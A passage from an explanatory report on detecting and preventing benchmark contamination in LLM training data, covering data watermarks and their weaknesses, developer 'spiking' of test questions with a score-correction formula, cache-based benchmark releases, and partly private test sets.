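Cruder marks are even easier to remove. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) describes adding random character sequences to documents, or replacing letters with identical-looking characters. In one version, the owner randomly decides whether to replace each of 28 characters, which allows about 268 million patterns. But *LexiMark* (2025) points out that a simple filter can find the random sequences. The lookalike characters also make a benchmark harder for models to read. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, these characters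 lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 69% to 44%.

Rewording weakens all the marks that depend on word choice. When Huang and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of the words in their marked MMLU questions, the average p-value rose from 0.00002 to 0.008, which is still a clear detection. They don't expect the mark to survive a thorough rewrite. Sander and colleagues warn that a developer could escape their test by rephrasing the questions or by training only on the answers. Distillation might also remove a mark unintentionally.

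### Marks that developers add themselves

A developer can also insert test questions at random into its own training data to help correct the model's scores. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) call this spiking in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. They studied pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether the developers had added test questions, between 1 and 256 times each. When average loss was used to detect inserted MMLU questions, the AUC was 0.53 for a single copy, 0.72 for 16 copies and 1.00 for 64 or more.

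Because the developer knows which questions it inserted, it can work out how likely the model is to have memorized a question with a given loss. About ten known questions are enough for this. If m is that probability, r is the estimated chance of a right answer without memorization, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the question counts towards the corrected score as:

m × r + (1 − m) × y

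A right answer to a question with m = 0.8 and r = 0.5 would count as 0.6 instead of 1. Estimating r is harder and takes much more data. Dropping the questions that look memorized doesn't require estimating r, but it gives the wrong score if the memorized questions are harder or easier than the rest. Outsiders would benefit from spiking only if developers agreed to do it and published the results.

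### Releasing tests that are hard to train on

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmark creators stop publishing questions as text. When a model reads a question, it stores intermediate numbers (the key-value cache) that it uses to write the answer. Benchmark creators would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish these numbers with the answer. An evaluator would convert the numbers to the internal format of the model being tested, which would continue from there. Web crawlers would not find the question text, which ordinary training needs.

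Al-Lawati and colleagues have proposed such a benchmark but haven't built one. They acknowledge that translation between models may introduce errors, that attacks can recover the text from the cache of some older kinds of model, and that the method doesn't suit conversations or tasks in which the model acts on its surroundings. Storage is manageable, since compression could reduce the cache for 100,000 tokens from 50 gigabytes to about 350 megabytes.

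The method would probably stop accidental contamination but not a determined developer. Anyone with the anchor model's weights could load the cache and ask the model to repeat the question. A developer could also train a model to produce the published answers from the published numbers, treated as a fixed input. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest withholding the anchor model's weights in sensitive cases, but evaluators would then depend on whoever holds them.

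Keeping the questions private is simpler, but outsiders then can't check the answer key for errors, rerun the test or judge what it measures. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that private testing limits how often people can test their models and puts open-source contributors at a disadvantage. The organizer also needs either the model's weights, which companies with closed models rarely share, or access through the company's API, which reveals the questions to the company. The organizer can test open-weight models on its own machines without revealing the questions.

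A benchmark author could compromise by publishing a random half of the questions and keeping the rest private. Anyone could then inspect the public half, and the private half would give dataset inference the well-matched reference set it usually lacks. Comparing a model's scores on the two halves would be less informative, because training on half of a benchmark can also raise the score on the other half, as it did for Olmo 3 on MuSR.

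None of these methods helps with tests already published without marks, such as MMLU, GSM8K and MATH-500. A marked new edition would reveal only whether later models had trained on that edition, and the old questions would remain in web crawls. For older tests, the closest substitute for a mark is accidental randomness, such as the arbitrary question order that Oren and colleagues' shuffling test relies on.
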